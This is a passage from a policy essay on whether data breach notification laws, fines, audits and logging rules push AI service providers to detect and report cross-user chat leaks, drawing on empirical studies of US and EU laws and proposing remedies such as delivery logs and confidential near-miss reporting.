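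A report can also start an investigation into the company's other practices. South Korea's PIPC, the data protection regulator that fined OpenAI, imposed a 12.836 billion won penalty and a separate 3 million won fine on the retailer GS Retail. Among other failings, the company had missed the 72-hour deadline for reporting an additional leak that affected 1,599 people. The smaller fine was presumably for missing that deadline, and it is close to the one OpenAI received for late notice. A company that expects a large security penalty has little financial reason to report a leak unless the regulator reduces the penalty for companies that do.

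The model leaves out people who would report a leak because the law requires it or because they think it is right. It also assumes the provider knows about the leak.

### Do customers and investors react?

*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no decline in revenue at a large US retailer after it disclosed a breach. The paper describes the threat to a company's reputation and sales as the main way disclosure laws are supposed to work, so the finding is some evidence against their effectiveness, though it comes from one company.

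FDD (2020), a Washington think tank, looked at 43 firms and found that measures of brand power and familiarity rose by 13–22% after an average-sized breach but fell by 14–18% after 11 of the largest breaches. News coverage makes a company more familiar even when the news is bad, which helps explain the rise. A leak of 12 chats would be far smaller than the breaches that did lasting damage.

Investors seem fairly calm too. The University of Vaasa's *Companies disclose more cybersecurity markets remain indifferent* describes a study of 3,440 US companies' filings for 2024, the first year they had to explain more fully how they manage cyber risk. Markets hardly reacted to the filings, but these cover a company's general arrangements, so the result is weaker evidence of how investors would respond to a particular leak.

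An AI provider's business customers may be harder to placate than shoppers. A hospital choosing an API has security staff who read incident reports, and it can often switch to a rival's model with modest software changes. Chat-app users have years of conversations in one place, which makes leaving harder, and they may not hear of a small leak. The loss of customers' trust is therefore more likely to put pressure on a provider's API business than on its consumer app, although a single cache may serve both.

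### What happened after the American laws

US states passed their notification laws in different years between 2003 and 2018, so researchers can compare states that already had a law with states that didn't.

The best-known study, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), used complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. It compared each state's complaints before and after its law, while allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

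Romanosky and colleagues didn't count breaches directly because a notification law makes more breaches public, so the reported number can rise even when security improves. They also point out that the laws could work through victims, who might freeze their credit, or through companies, which might invest in security. The 6.1% figure covers both, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from companies.

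Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, counted breaches using reports from 2005 to 2019. They found no fall in the number of breaches or records involved. Identity theft declined up to 2010, but not over the whole period. They describe the results as precise estimates of no effect, but the estimates cover only reported breaches. A real fall could be hidden if companies also became more willing to report.

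Vaaler and Greenwood suggest that inconsistent standards and poor public information may explain the disappointing results. In its *Data Breach Notification Laws Survey 2026* (2026), Privacy Rights Clearinghouse criticises some states for still keeping the reports they receive confidential. The organisation's public database has more than 85,000 notifications, but customers can't use unpublished reports to compare companies.

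The details of a notification law may matter more than whether a state has one. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) uses a method called synthetic control, which compares each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states. The mix estimates what would have happened without the provision.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
| --- | --- |
| Companies must notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
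| The duty also covers encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
| Basic duty to tell people, or a right to sue | About 3–5% fewer |
| Companies must give notice even when they judge the risk low | About 5% more |

The direct evidence on companies' behaviour is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Web servers normally send visitors' browsers a message identifying their software, and the Internet Archive had stored these messages for years. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) used them to measure how promptly 213,810 companies updated their servers. After California passed the first notification law in 2002, companies headquartered there used software that was 1.8–2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been. One estimate is equivalent to about ten days. Large companies responded most.

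Ten days is a small gain, and newer software is a poor measure of how well a service keeps its customers' data separate. Wyze's camera leak came from a newly installed caching library, so updating promptly can introduce this kind of fault. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* offers some broader support. It found that companies were more likely to increase their investment in cybersecurity after states passed notification laws, and that shareholders' risk fell.

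Together, the studies make it plausible that notification rules modestly improve ordinary security, but they are harder to apply to leaked chats. Three of the five measure identity theft, which a leaked conversation seldom causes. Part of any reduction in identity theft probably came from victims who froze their credit, and a person whose diagnosis has been disclosed to a stranger has no similar way to limit the harm.

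### Fines without audits

Research on the European duty has been more theoretical. In *An analysis of the effectiveness of the EU data breach notification obligation*, Nieuwesteeg and Faure (2018) ask whether companies would report breaches voluntarily and how authorities can get them to comply. In the simple model above, a company with no legal duty to report faces no fine for silence, so only the fear of losing trust could persuade it to report.

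Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, add audits. In their model, companies decide how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches they detect. An authority audits some of them at random and fines any that have an unreported breach. A company caught this way pays the fine, F, and also the cost of disclosure that it had tried to avoid. It therefore reports only if the chance of an audit is at least

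R ÷ (R + F)

With the paper's example values of 0.2 for R and 1 for F, the authority has to audit one company in six. With the Italian figures, the chance of an audit has to be 100,000 ÷ 420,000, or 24%. No data protection authority audits close to a quarter of the companies it supervises. A fine of €10 million would lower the required chance to 1%, so an authority that can't afford many audits has to threaten large fines instead.

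Auditors can't distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. In Laube and Böhme's example, companies miss 20% of breaches, so heavier fines also penalise honest companies. Laube and Böhme conclude that it may be hard to set fines at a level where the law does more good than harm. In their model, the case for reporting is strongest when security failures spread easily between companies, reporting costs little, the authority gives useful advice and companies detect most of their breaches.

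AI services meet some of these conditions. Many providers use the same open-source programs, so advice about one fault could protect several of them. But leaks are hard to detect, because a misdelivered reply looks like any other unless the service has recorded whom it was meant for.

### Convenient dates and unwritten reports

Companies can also appear to meet a deadline by reporting a later discovery date. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, studied 250 incidents that companies disclosed between 2010 and 2021. Executives and other insiders sold unusually many shares in the ten days before the company's stated discovery date, and sales then returned to normal. Insider sales did not rise comparably at similar companies without an incident.

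About 24% of the incidents had such extra sales, averaging roughly $1 million, probably because some insiders already knew. An unusual sale doesn't prove that the company gave a false date, so 24% is not an estimate of how many companies lied. But these sales were more common when the incident was severe or the company faced a reporting deadline, and less common when its internal controls were strong or the risk of a lawsuit was high.

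Under the GDPR, an AI provider has a particularly easy excuse for dating its awareness of a breach late, because it can say it thought the first complaint described a hallucination. In the Twitter case, the Irish regulator asked when the company should have known, which makes this excuse less useful. Time-stamped complaints and request identifiers also weaken the excuse, if the provider keeps them.

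Fear of lawsuits may lead companies to report dates honestly, but it can also discourage them from writing down what went wrong. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods) describes how lawyers have come to run companies' responses to cyberattacks. Legal privilege can keep communications with a lawyer out of court, so companies hope that findings made under a lawyer's direction will stay confidential. To protect this confidentiality, lawyers may tell investigators not to write a final report or limit who sees their conclusions.

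This could be harmful after a cross-user leak, because engineers can't prevent a repeat unless they know which component matched a user to the wrong text. Companies can respond that they would investigate less thoroughly without privilege. A possible compromise is to require a factual report on the cause and keep legal advice privileged. Alston & Bird describes a 2026 Connecticut bill that would require companies to carry out and report a forensic investigation after a "massive" breach. A requirement limited to massive breaches would not cover a leak of 12 chats.

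### Do the rules reward poor logs?

Suppose two providers have the same cache fault. One records which account each reply belongs to and which account receives it, so it finds 12 misdeliveries and has to report them. The other keeps no such records, dismisses a few complaints as hallucinations and reports nothing. The careful provider bears both the expense of keeping logs and the consequences of reporting what it found in them.

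European law addresses this in two ways. Poor detection can itself breach the duty of security, and a controller without good logs will struggle to justify not reporting. But an authority can use these rules only if it learns of the fault, and poor logs make that less likely because they leave less for an employee or an investigator to find. In the simple model, the careless provider lowers q by keeping poor logs.

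Laube and Böhme's second model, in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), predicts almost the opposite problem, that companies will spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. This eases the worry that companies will keep too few logs, but their work on reporting assumes that an audit reveals every breach. If a provider has deleted the text and never recorded who received it, an auditor may find nothing either, and the provider then has much less to fear from not knowing about the breach.

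Good logs save money once a fault becomes public. A provider that has them can write to the 12 people affected, but without them it may have to warn all 1,912 users and admit that it doesn't know whose text leaked. A provider that expects its faults to become public therefore has a good reason to keep logs. The objection is strongest for small leaks that will probably stay hidden, because the present rules reward providers for knowing less about them. The problem would grow if the EU required reports only for high-risk breaches.

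Regulators could remove most of the advantage of not keeping logs by penalising services that fail to record where their replies go, rather than those that fail to report a leak. An auditor can check for these records at any time, without first proving that a leak happened.

### Too many notices

The Dutch data protection authority received 27,000 notifications in 2019, more than 70 a day. Bart Custers, a law professor at Leiden University, argued that the duty to notify was failing to achieve its objectives, which were to make organisations improve their security in advance and respond faster (*Bart Custers on notification obligation data leaks*, Leiden University, 2020). But the number of notifications alone can't settle whether the duty had failed, because a country where everybody obeys the law will also have many.

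Notice fatigue is a better-supported worry. People who receive a letter about every trivial incident may ignore a serious one. Kesari found about 5% more identity theft reports under laws that require notice even of low-risk breaches. Because the study measured reports rather than thefts, the increase may instead reflect people checking their accounts after a letter and reporting thefts they would otherwise have missed.

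These results support treating regulators and individuals differently. A regulator has staff to sort reports and can learn from a leak that harmed nobody, whereas a user can do nothing about a stranger having seen their recipe request. The Digital Omnibus would remove most of the difference between the GDPR's thresholds for notifying the authority and notifying the people affected. Kesari's finding that notifying regulators had one of the largest benefits is a reason to be cautious about that change. However, the study compared laws with and without a duty to notify regulators and didn't test where the threshold should be.

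Yearly reporting, which HIPAA already allows for small breaches, could preserve most of the information in individual reports with less work. An AI provider could send its regulator an annual table of low-risk misdeliveries, listing the component at fault and the time taken to notice each one. Ten leaks from the same cache would stand out in the table, even if none warranted its own report.

### Secrets, near misses and stolen models

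The GDPR's duty to notify applies only to breaches of personal data, which is an odd limit for a rule that is supposed to improve security. It doesn't cover a leaked chemical formula, even one worth millions, or a reply that is blocked before it reaches the wrong user. Yet when a check like the one OpenAI added after March 2023 blocks a reply, engineers learn as much about the fault as they would from a leak.

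Thieves who copy a model's weights may take no personal data. They could remove the model's safeguards and use it for fraud or cyberattacks, which might harm far more people than a chat shown to the wrong user. California's SB 53 covers unauthorised access to weights only if it causes death or injury.

Defenders of the present rules can reply that each of these problems should be handled outside those rules. A company, unlike an ordinary chat user, can negotiate a contract clause that requires notice if its secrets leak. A data protection authority has no special ability to judge how dangerous a stolen model is, and giving it that job could distract it from protecting people's privacy.

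The reply is persuasive on model weights, which need a different regulator. It works for secrets only if the customer is large enough to negotiate or the standard contract is good. It doesn't deal with near misses, since no customer has suffered a leak and contracts are unlikely to require the provider to disclose a near miss.

### Alternatives to more notices

Most of the possible remedies would supplement notification duties. In the simple model, they change what a provider loses by reporting, change the chance of discovery, change what the provider loses if caught, or prevent the leak.

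| Remedy | Main effect | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential near-miss reports | Lower the cost of reporting | Customers don't learn which provider had the fault |
| Required tenant-isolation tests | Find faults before a leak | Miss rare faults |
| Delivery logs without text | Raise the chance of discovery | Can miss a leak inside the model's context |
| Contract penalties for late notice | Raise the cost of hiding a leak | Help few consumers |
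| Wider AI incident laws | Cover secrets and model weights | More overlapping reports |

Delivery logs look the most useful, because several of the other remedies depend on knowing that a leak happened. The service would label each reply with its owner when the model generates it, then compare the label with the receiving account just before delivery. If they differ, the service can block the reply and record the mismatch. It has to add the label at generation because a label added after a mix-up would name the wrong owner and hide the leak.

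The log also needs a fingerprint of each reply so that the provider can match complaints to replies. An ordinary fingerprint of a very short reply is easy to reverse, because anyone can compute the fingerprint of "yes" and look for it. Computing the fingerprints with a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret. If each record takes about 100 bytes, a service that sends a billion replies a day would produce about 100 gigabytes of logs a day, which is cheap to store. The provider also has to label retrieved documents and memories to catch a reply to Ben that draws on Ann's document.

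Isolation tests can use the same method as the Dragos researchers, who put a unique web address in each prompt. A tester opens accounts for two invented customers, puts different unique phrases in each and checks whether any phrase appears in the other account. The test should include cancelled requests, which triggered the ChatGPT fault, as well as overloaded servers and restarts.

If a fault misdelivers one reply in 1,000, 3,000 test requests have a 95% chance of revealing it. If it misdelivers one in a million, the chance is only 0.3%, yet a service with 100 million requests a day would leak about 100 replies daily. A provider that passes a test therefore still needs to keep logs. A regulator would also have to update the required tests as serving programs change, or providers would be passing tests for faults they no longer have.

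Aviation offers a model for reporting near misses. In the United States, NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. An independent body could do the same for AI services and publish a technical description of each fault without naming the provider. The protection should end once a user's text has reached a stranger, or providers could use it to avoid telling victims. Because there are so few large providers, rivals might guess which one had sent a report.

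Business customers can put penalties in their contracts without waiting for legislation, but a badly designed penalty can encourage concealment. Suppose a contract makes the provider pay €500,000 for any leak. With the earlier figures, reporting would then cost €600,000 and being caught would cost €820,000, so hiding the leak would be cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery was above 73%. If the provider owed the €500,000 only for late notice, reporting would still cost €100,000, and hiding would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery was below 12%.

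Requiring the provider to pay for any leak gives it a reason to prevent leaks, so a customer may want a contract that sets one payment for a reported leak and a much larger one for a hidden leak. Small customers who accept standard terms will rarely get either.

Wider incident laws could require providers of widely used AI services to report any failure to keep customers' data separate, even when the data isn't personal. They could also require providers to report stolen model weights before anyone is hurt. Such a law would cover the leaked formula and let one authority see faults across the industry. A provider might then have to report the same faulty cache to privacy, cybersecurity and AI authorities, each with its own deadline. A shared form would reduce the work, but trade secrets and details of faults that other providers haven't yet fixed would need protection.
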